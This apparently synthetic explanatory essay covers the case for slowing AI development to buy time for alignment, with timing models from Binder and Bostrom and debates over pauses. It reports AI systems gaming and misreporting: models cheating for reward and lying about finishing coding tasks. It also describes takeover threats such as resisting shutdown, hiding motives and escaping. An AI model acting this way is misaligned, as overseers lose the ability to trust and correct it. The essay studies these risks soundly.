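# How time bought by slowing AI development could lead to aligned superintelligence

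## What buying time means, and what the time would have to produce

Many AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies want to slow or pause AI development before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers intend, even when the system could get away with something else. They think nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems more capable than people, and they hope people can learn how with more time. Buying time means deliberately gaining that extra time.

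The danger they have in mind is loss of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's February 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes it as the extreme case of AI systems seeking power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to seek. Such systems might resist shutdown, misrepresent their motives or try to escape from the computers that hold them. If this went far enough, AI systems acting on their own would dominate the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith thinks many kinds of advanced system might have a reason to behave this way, because power is useful for so many goals.

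Some people close to the technology think the danger is near. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of public lectures, Paul Christiano (2026) said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make an AI takeover about as likely as not. Christiano, who co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots, admits that he has no quantitative model behind this estimate. He is pessimistic because of how companies train their systems. They reward models for high scores, the models learn to cheat to get them, and penalizing the cheating sometimes leads to cleverer cheating.

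In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked companies to limit how fast they improve their models so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that people "used that time to advance alignment" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The benefit depends on that condition, because if nobody learns anything about alignment in the extra time, the same companies will build the same system by the same methods a year or two later.

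### Halts, slowdowns and exits

Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean deliberately slowing or stopping AI capability growth for safety, whether one developer does it or many do. A halt stops growth in frontier capability, the capability of the most powerful existing systems, while a slowdown lets that growth continue at a limited pace.

Anthropic gave a small example of buying time in November 2026, when it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest start. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. According to Ortutay, he wants rules that would block the training or deployment of models above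 certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

A rule of that kind includes a condition for continuing development, which a delay measured only in weeks lacks. The exit from a period of restraint is how its planners intend it to end, including the condition that must be met first. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping dangerous development, from "green-lighting", or letting development proceed once it is suitably safe. Some plans include only red-lighting. Their supporters intend to work out the rest once the situation is stable, or to wait for broad scientific and public consensus. Carlsmith concedes that red-lighting alone could be worthwhile if further progress is dangerous enough. But he doubts that anyone could sustain it for decades, and he suspects that governments are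 less likely to adopt a plan with no serious provision for continuing development.

### The capability frontier and the safety range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, March 2025) presents a simple model that helps show why a delay has to produce something. The model places the power of one AI developer's systems on a single scale. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To reach superintelligence safely, the developer has to widen the safety range until it includes superintelligence, and keep the frontier inside that range along the way.

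Carlsmith names three "security factors" that decide whether this succeeds:

- Safety progress widens the range. Better control over an AI system's motives would count, and so would tighter limits on what a misbehaving system could do.
- Risk evaluation locates the edge of the range and the position of the frontier. Its tools include tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use.
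- Capability restraint holds the frontier back.

He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it with (risk evaluation). They can also stand still (restraint), which doesn't melt the slime but gives them time to melt it with the lamp.

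This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a delay. Superintelligence begins at level 10. A developer's frontier is at level 5 and its safety range ends at level 4, so it already has a system that it cannot safely handle. Its frontier normally rises by two levels a year, but the developer halts for two years and then returns to its old pace. Both during and after the halt, the safety range widens by one level a year if safety progress is fast, or by a quarter of a level a year if it is slow.

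| Edge of the safety range | Fast safety progress | Slow safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (frontier at 5) | 4 | 4 |
| After the two-year halt (frontier still at 5) | 6 | 4.5 |
| When the frontier reaches 10, after the halt | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| When the frontier reaches 10, without any halt | 6.5 | 4.6 |

If progress is slow, the frontier is still outside the range when the halt ends. The developer then reaches superintelligence two years later than it would have without the halt, and 4.9 levels beyond what it can handle instead of 5.4.

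Fast progress does much better, since the halt ends with the frontier a full level inside the range. But resuming development at the old pace uses up that margin in one year, and superintelligence arrives a level and a half outside the range. The range does not reach level 10 until four years after the halt, so to get there safely, the developer would have to take at least four years, averaging no more than one and a quarter levels a year. In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith thinks it misleading to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would apply restraint again at each new level of capability.

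Both columns also assume that the developer can judge its own position correctly. A developer in the slow column that mistook 4.5 for 5.5 would end its halt on schedule, believing it was safe.

Carlsmith calls the model highly simplified. Real capability has many dimensions, for example, and real safety is a matter of probabilities. For a delay the most important simplification is probably the single developer, because one company's halt does nothing to hold back another company's frontier. (Published safety research can widen everyone's range, so a company that stops may still help the others.)

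Carlsmith distinguishes the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, which people can't control, from a civilisation's competence, meaning the range of such facts it could cope with. Amodei makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. A delay doesn't change the technical facts, and it can raise competence only through what people get done while it lasts.

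### Victory and costly non-failure

Carlsmith distinguishes two outcomes that avoid loss of control. "Victory" also means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and much faster science, while "costly non-failure" means giving up some of those benefits. He prefers victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

A permanent ban on superintelligence aims at costly non-failure, which means avoiding catastrophe but giving up the benefits superintelligence could bring. Its supporters don't want it to end, so it shouldn't be judged as a delay that failed to produce anything. People often call for a ban and a pause together, which makes the two easy to confuse. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, who in November 2026 called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on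 artificial superintelligence in a single sentence. Supporters of a pause need to explain what comes after it, while supporters of a ban need to explain how it could last.

Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that it won't be an option anyway, because restraint in practice will be too imperfect. If he is right, a ban would eventually lapse and so would only delay superintelligence, and whoever then builds it will have only what people learned in the meantime.

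Safe access to the least powerful system that still counts as superintelligent would be enough for victory in Carlsmith's sense, since such a system could help make its successors safe, or tell its makers that it did not know how. Victory does not require safety for all time, or methods that would work on the most powerful AI physically possible. It might not even require superintelligent AI agents. Carlsmith counts faithful emulations of human brains as humans, and it would also be a victory if their work could bring roughly the same benefits as those agents.

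### Waystations and the four routes

Most plans set an intermediate goal between slowing AI development and reaching safe superintelligence. Carlsmith calls such a goal a waystation, an achievement that makes the rest of the path to safe superintelligence easier. His examples include a global halt and a large advance in interpretability, the science of what happens inside AI models. He writes that "a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there." A halt alone does poorly by that standard. It keeps the frontier from advancing, but as Carlsmith says, people who had won a global pause would still have to work out how to proceed from there.

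Developers could use part of the time to improve their ability to stop later. Christiano thinks that they should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop when stopping matters most. This could make a later pause longer or firmer, but it doesn't settle what that pause would be for, and there are four routes that offer an answer.

A mature alignment science would let researchers predict whether a training method will leave a more capable system aligned before anyone builds that system. Human researchers could develop this science, or AI systems could do most of the work, which is called automated alignment research. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in automation because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow.

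Human cognitive enhancement means using genetic, medical or device-based methods to improve human reasoning. The hope is that enhanced researchers could solve alignment, which may be too hard for today's researchers. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favour a global halt followed by enhancement.

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the computation of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, as AI systems can. If they also kept the motives of the people they were based on, they might serve as trusted researchers and overseers while others built superintelligence.

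Staged scaling means raising AI capability in limited steps, each allowed only after safety checks on the previous one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan of this kind. The steps may lead to a handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems take over the work of building their successors and the decisions involved.

These routes act on different parts of Carlsmith's model. Alignment science widens the safety range directly. Enhancement and emulation may leave the range almost unchanged for years, in the hope that far better researchers will then widen it quickly. Staged scaling moves the frontier up in small steps, keeping it within the safety range, and relies on researchers learning something from each new system about the next. One route can also lead into another. Carlsmith points out that enhanced researchers may eventually have to start work on AI systems, and the problems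 of safety progress and green-lighting would then return.

### Five questions for each route

A route turns delay into a strategy only if its supporters can answer five questions.

1. What does the time produce? "More safety research" names an activity. An answer has to name a result, such as a theory that makes correct predictions or a running emulation of a known person.
2. By what steps does time produce it? Some work goes faster with more money, more people or more AI labour. Other work has to wait for something slow, such as a biological experiment or a child growing up.
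3. Does it arrive before the restraint breaks? A thirty-year programme is no use inside a five-year halt, however sound the science.
4. Does it make the last step to superintelligence safer? A result can be real and still fall short here. Methods that work on today's systems might fail on a system able to outwit the people who check it, and a cleverer researcher is not for that reason a more trustworthy one.
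5. How would anyone know it is ready? Somebody has to decide that the exit condition holds, probably under commercial and political pressure to decide early. If the standard is too lax, the frontier moves out past the edge of the range while everyone believes it is inside. If no result could ever meet the standard, the delay becomes a permanent ban that nobody chose.

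## Formal models of how long to wait

Carlsmith's model of a frontier and a safety range includes no downside to waiting, so a developer who can widen the range at all does best to wait until it covers superintelligence, even if that takes a century. Other models include the downsides of each year of delay and compare them with the safety that the year adds.

### Binder's rule

Binder published one of the simplest of these models in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as balancing the background risk that builds up during a wait against the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. Binder assumes that humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time, that an aligned one would make humanity permanently safe, and that a misaligned one would cause extinction. The only aim is to maximize the chance that humanity becomes safe.

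The model needs three numbers:

- h is the background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic.
- P₀ is the chance that a system launched today would cause extinction.
- k is the yearly rate at which safety work cuts that risk. At k = 10%, the risk halves about every seven years.

The chance of surviving a wait of t years is exp(−ht), and the launch risk at the end of it is P₀·exp(−kt). A good outcome requires both surviving the wait and launching successfully, so its probability is

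exp(−ht) × (1 − P₀·exp(−kt))

To find the best t, let p be the launch risk that remains at some moment and consider waiting slightly longer. Safety work reduces p at the rate k·p, which is the gain. The background hazard matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is h·(1 − p). While p is large, the gain exceeds the cost. The best moment to launch comes when they are equal:

k·p = h·(1 − p), and therefore p = h / (h + k)

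If today's risk is already below that level, waiting only makes the expected outcome worse. Otherwise the best wait is ln(P₀/p)/k years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose P₀ is 50% and k is 10% a year. The table gives the best wait for three values of h. An immediate launch would have a 50% chance of success in every row.

| Yearly hazard h | What the hazard represents | Risk left at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
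|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Extinction from other causes | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 2.5% | Ordinary death, for someone with 40 years left on average | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 5.1% | Extinction from other causes, plus a 5% yearly chance that restraint collapses | 34% | 4 years | 54% |

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the values are illustrative. In the middle row, the good outcome is that a particular person lives to see a successful launch, so the hazard is that person's mortality.

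The bottom row rests on the extreme assumption that a collapse of restraint means total loss. If a collapse only meant that somebody launched at the level of risk reached by then, the best plan would still be to wait 39 years. Safety work done before the collapse would still have lowered the risk, so the possibility of a collapse would be no reason to launch sooner. Fragile restraint shortens the best wait only to the extent that a collapse is worse than a deliberate launch on the same day, for instance because the least careful developer launches first.

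Under Binder's rule, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about when to launch. At k = 10%, someone who cares only about their own survival should launch once the risk falls below 20%, while someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait until it reaches 1%. A safety advance that cut the risk from 25% to 15% could therefore make matters worse, because the self-interested actor would then launch a system that humanity would do better to keep improving.

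### Counting the lives of people now alive

Much of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on extinction risk gives great weight to future generations, but his 2026 working paper uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard also counts people who might live later. Extinction is far worse by that standard because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

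Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average living person another 40 years. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

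(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that threshold would drop to 33%.

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. His formula is close to Binder's, with ordinary mortality as the background hazard. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk equals (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate of safety progress. For a 50% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, nearly the same as in the middle row above.

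The next table lists some of the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. For a 95% initial risk and progress of 1% a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, but a reader who recalculated its table found that the formula gives about 31.4.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
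| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and when it is very fast, a short wait removes nearly all the risk. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates, where each year still reduces the risk enough to justify the delay but the work takes many years.

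When safety progress is slow, launching early can mean accepting a high risk. Under Bostrom's formula, a planner should launch at any risk below about 69% if progress is 1% a year. The cutoff falls to about 19% at 10% a year and about 3% at 50% a year. A planner might therefore choose a short delay either because safety work is nearly finished or because it is too slow to be worth waiting for.

Bostrom also varies how much people value future years. He first discounts later years by 3% a year, then makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, then adds diminishing returns, so that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. For a 50% initial risk and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years before these changes, then 11.3, 6.7 and 8.4 years as each is added. Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the answer without overturning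 it, but this is less true when progress is slow. At 1% a year, the same three changes move the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years, back to launching now, and then to waiting 4.4 years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom first treats the rate of safety progress as constant. Later in the paper, he makes it depend on whether the dangerous system exists yet. Phase 1 lasts until a superintelligence is technically ready to deploy. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theories, because they don't know the final design. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it at scale.

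Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2. Researchers could finally test the actual system under controlled conditions, and could use its own abilities to speed up their work. He expects the gains to shrink as they solve the easier problems, so he divides the pause into four parts:

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
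| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% |

Under these assumptions, the first 16 months of the pause remove almost half of the remaining risk. Over the next five years, the risk falls by 5% a year, which removes less than a quarter of what is left.

Bostrom runs eight scenarios. The system becomes available after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and safety work proceeds at 5% or 10% a year, both before then and in part 2c. The table gives the best pauses for the four scenarios with 5% progress. The initial risk is the risk of launching today, so in the lower rows the risk has already fallen considerably by the time the pause begins.

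| Years until the system exists | 20% initial risk | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few values recur because they mark the ends of the parts. Part 2a ends after 0.3 years (about 4 months), 2b after 1.3 years and 2c after 6.3 years. Progress slows abruptly at those points, so they are natural places to stop. A pause of 1.3 years therefore follows mostly from assuming that the good period lasts 1.3 years. If that period lasted five years, the best pauses would be longer.

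Bostrom also lets the planner shorten Phase 1, and in many cases the best plan is to rush. In the scenario with ten years until the system exists, 5% progress and a 50% initial risk, the best plan is to get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before the default date. On the paper's assumptions, rushing gives a launch risk of about 26%, while keeping to the default schedule and then pausing for the same 1.3 years would lower it to about 16%. By the person-affecting standard, the earlier date is worth the extra ten percentage points of risk.

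This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. The reasoning depends on the windfall, and researchers disagree about whether safety work needs stronger models. If it doesn't, rushing through Phase 1 loses much of its appeal. Following the motto would also require a developer that has just won a race to leave its system unused for a year or more. Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to choose than the arrival date, which depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition.

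In another version, the planner doesn't know how risky the system is. The system's risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner uses each result to update its estimate of the risk, then decides whether to launch or keep working.

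The tests always help on average, but they don't always lengthen the wait. In one scenario with a five-year Phase 1, they extend the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where the system already exists, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner no longer has to hold back systems that keep passing. An exit condition based on evidence therefore does better than a fixed date. But Bostrom's tests are crude and can seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that their value depends on whether the people in charge would stop if a system failed a test.

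### Whose interests count

Critics have mostly attacked the paper for counting only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this focus striking because Bostrom did so much to get people thinking about the far future. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom can argue that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the more modest claim that hurrying follows from a standard he need not endorse.

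Bostrom answered similar complaints in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, worth working out separately before combining it with the other parts. He has also written several papers from the impersonal standpoint, including a 2003 paper that found even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

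A subtler objection accepts that only existing people count. Jan Kulveit, a commenter, pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children roughly cancels out, because people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. That is a fair answer about children already born, but nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom said this wish belonged in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside. But living people hold it, so a full account of their interests would include it.

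Another commenter doubted that the wish is strong. People have fewer children than they used to and do little about climate change. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked most directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

Even slight concern for future generations could change the timing considerably. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Every delay in Bostrom's table grew by at least four years. With a 50% sacrifice, every delay was at least 28 years. The calculation finds the longest wait people would accept, but waiting that long would be pointless if safety work had stalled. The result shows that the urgency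 in the basic model comes from giving future generations no weight.

A commenter objected to the 97% threshold, noting that the simple model cannot distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous. Bostrom replied that the threshold is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. However, the paper's own table of these thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

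Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks anyone about to launch a superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's general answer is that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who would decide for humanity.

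### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom acknowledges that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die while waiting for it. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to survive until then. That 50-year wait would add less risk of death than a ten-year wait at current mortality rates.

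He also reruns the multiphase model with mortality dropping to its post-launch level as soon as the system exists. If the system is available now and the initial risk is 80%, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years. If he also halves the discount rate to 1.5%, the best pause is almost 34 years.

One commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. The main tables hold mortality constant, which assumes no major advance. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. He admitted that he had no numbers. This omission probably matters more for long delays. At any plausible death rate, a two-year pause adds only a small chance of dying before superintelligence arrives, but the case for waiting thirty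 years gets much stronger if most people can expect to live through it.

Commenters also questioned the assumed benefits of superintelligence. The 1,400-year figure depends on everyone getting the new treatments, and the models leave out futures in which a small group controls the AI and mistreats everyone else. Smaller or less certain benefits would favour longer waits.

### Pauses that go wrong

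The planner in these models can choose a date. In practice nobody has that control, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI capability jumps when it ends. A pause might also become a permanent ban, because there would always be some reason to wait longer.

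The dangers of a pause depend on what kind it is. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions without a new regulator, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, including longer than it is needed. A tightly enforced international ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom thinks rules that allow deployment once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright moratorium, but he doubts anyone could specify the standards precisely enough.

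A commenter who supports a pause dismissed most of the list as descriptions of failed pauses. The commenter argued that a successful pause would also stop progress on chips and algorithms, and would end only when the world agreed that it was safe to continue or agreed to take the risk. But governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so they have to consider how it might fail. The comment is more persuasive as a description of what a good agreement would have to cover than as a reason to dismiss the list.

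The formulas can represent some of these failures. If restraint is likely to break down in a harmful way, h is higher. If the work moves into secret programmes with less competent safety teams, k is lower. A jump in capability at the end of a pause is harder to represent, because launch risk in the models only falls with time.

### The rate of safety progress is an input

Binder and Bostrom choose k (or r) and calculate the consequences, without deriving it from a theory of alignment or from data on past research. The safety windfall is also an assumption, though Bostrom gives reasons for it. The models therefore show how long a delay is worth having if safety work goes at a given speed, but they can't show that a delay would make anyone safer.

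In Binder's model with fragile restraint (h = 5.1%, P₀ = 50%), increasing the speed k from 10% to 50% shortens the best wait only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.4 years, but raises the chance of a good outcome from 54% to 76%. In that case, planners would gain far more from improving the work than from getting the length of the pause exactly right.

The four routes are rival accounts of what would make k large, and they differ in when the progress would come. Enhancement and emulation would probably bring it late, and Binder's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a late start matters. Suppose a route produces nothing for 20 years and then cuts the risk at k = 50% a year, starting from P₀ = 50%. If the only hazard is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, following this route to its best launch date gives a 97% chance of a good outcome. For a person facing ordinary mortality, the chance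 is 51%, barely better than the 50% from launching at once. With the 5% yearly chance of a ruinous collapse, it is 28%.

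## Alignment research during a pause: the arguments and the experiments

Binder and Bostrom had to assume a rate of safety progress because nobody has measured one, but Carlsmith has estimated how fast it would need to be for delay to be worthwhile. He puts the yearly background risk at about 0.75% for the average person and 0.1% for civilisation. Another year of delay would then be worthwhile if that year's research cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades. His estimate assumes that alignment researchers can make progress while AI capability stands still, and people disagree about whether they can.

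### What a mature alignment science would contain

A mature alignment science would need at least these parts:

- **Predictions of how training shapes goals.** Given a training method and its data, researchers could say what the system will end up aiming for, including in situations that the training never covered.
- **Tests that separate an aligned system from one that only appears aligned.** A system with hidden aims has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence on its own.
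- **Methods that still work when the system is more capable than its examiners.** Much of today's training rewards answers that people or other models judge to be good. Once the judges can't tell good answers from bad ones, the same training rewards whatever convinces them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that progress in alignment research is harder to measure than progress in capability. Capability researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know how a system would behave when it could cause serious harm, but they can't observe this directly without putting a possibly misaligned system in that position. Instead, they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the real system.

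### A science of intelligence behind a twenty-year ban

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes using a long ban on superintelligence to develop a new science of intelligence. In Phase 0, countries adopt laws and set up institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, international institutions keep rivalry between states or rogue development from causing those measures to collapse. Phase 2 is for building "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) and ways to engineer AI that is safe by design.

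The only duration the summary gives is 20 years, which is how long the ban should hold. It doesn't estimate how long the science would take. Phase 2 also assumes that a stable international system already exists, so unless the research starts early, each year of negotiation leaves less time for research.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, in the interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, describes a science that would let engineers predict how powerful a system would be, what it could and couldn't do, and how it might fail before they build it. They could find the level of intelligence at which AI becomes able to overpower people and stop short of it by a safety margin, as engineers do with other dangerous technologies. Miotti wants researchers to start by measuring how AI systems perform on the same tasks as remote workers, because ordinary benchmarks mostly rank one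 model against another. Researchers would then develop a general theory from the results.

His interviewer objected that inventors usually get a product working before anyone has a grand theory, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti agreed that companies are building AI in this order, but said that while people can learn from an exploded factory or a crashed plane, they may get no second attempt with a technology whose failures could reach everyone. He pointed out that the makers of the first atomic bomb worried it might ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed a theory of nuclear physics to calculate whether it would.

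This is a good reason to want the theory first, but it doesn't show that twenty years of research would produce it. The theory may also be hard to develop in advance, since much of thermodynamics came from people studying steam engines that already worked.

A science of intelligence would also not be enough for alignment, because knowing exactly how capable a system is doesn't reveal what it will do with its abilities. Miotti doesn't need to close this gap because he doesn't want his plan to end in superintelligence. He hopes for powerful tools that stay below the dangerous level, like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone who wanted to continue to superintelligence afterwards would still have to learn how training shapes goals.

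### Whether research stalls when models stop improving

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause would damage the research it is supposed to make time for. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to observe how it behaves, correct it and observe it again. A pause when she wrote would have limited them to models no stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

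Her evidence is the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. By her account, little of this work has lasted. MIRI has admitted that its efforts failed, and many researchers now see Stuart Russell's "assistance game" programme, begun in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She expects another pause to bring a "winter" in which false but plausible ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

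The comparison is limited because a pause now would leave researchers with models that write software and run experiments, which nobody had before 2020. The record is therefore mainly a reason to worry about a pause that also bans experiments on AI systems. MIRI may have failed because the problem is very hard, in which case later approaches could fail too.

Existing models also still offer plenty to study. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which AI companies gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But both models are far more capable than GPT-4, and a halt in 2023 would have kept researchers from studying them, which supports part of Belrose's case.

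Some people who share her concern favour a conditional pause. Developers would continue until a model showed a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running. They would then stop until they could show they had dealt with the risk. As in Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", researchers would spend the pause studying stronger models, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments to pause for longer. This only works if the tests detect the dangerous ability before the model is too dangerous to study.

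A longer pause also risks a larger jump in capability when it ends, a danger Bostrom lists. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. A long ban would therefore have to restrict chips too, or end very gradually.

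Belrose also doubts that alignment requires much new science. Researchers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which they can't do with a brain. The standard training algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all these connections in whatever direction improves the model's score. She thinks gradient descent would almost surely weaken a model's secret plan to kill people, because it favours the simplest solution that scores well and the plan would add nothing to the score.

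Belrose's argument for optimism depends on which behaviour the score rewards. If a model can score higher by deceiving the people who grade it, gradient descent will strengthen the deception. Christiano describes this kind of problem in his account of models that learn to cheat for reward. So Belrose's optimism is most convincing where graders can recognise bad behaviour, and superintelligence is worrying largely because graders might not recognise it.

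### Research that has to happen in sequence

Supporters of a later pause expect the years before it to be less productive for alignment than the years after, but those earlier years could still be hard to replace. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from research that has to happen in series because each step depends on the one before. A hundred teams can test a hundred training methods at once, but nobody can run the experiment a theory suggests until someone has found the theory, and that may require a concept nobody has thought of yet.

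Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme would take one team 20 years, and that 6 of those years are work that must be done in sequence. Ten teams sharing the other 14 years of work would need 6 + 14/10 = 7.4 years. A hundred teams would need a little over 6 years, and no number of teams could finish in less than 6. Extra money therefore can't always replace extra time. If the sequential part of alignment research takes longer than the pause, a crash programme would fail however many people joined it.

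Automation could shorten the serial part as well as the parallel part, because AI systems doing research can think faster than people as well as work in greater numbers. But they would still have to wait for experiments. If a test of a training method takes three months and the next test depends on its result, thinking faster between the two saves little time.

### Leaving room for research

Carlsmith thinks restraint is difficult partly because it must still permit the alignment research it is supposed to buy time for. If AI systems are to do much of that research, the rules must let researchers use sufficiently capable models and enough computing power to run them. Some people would forbid even this, because they distrust alignment research on anything like today's AI or fear that it would lead to breakthroughs in capability.

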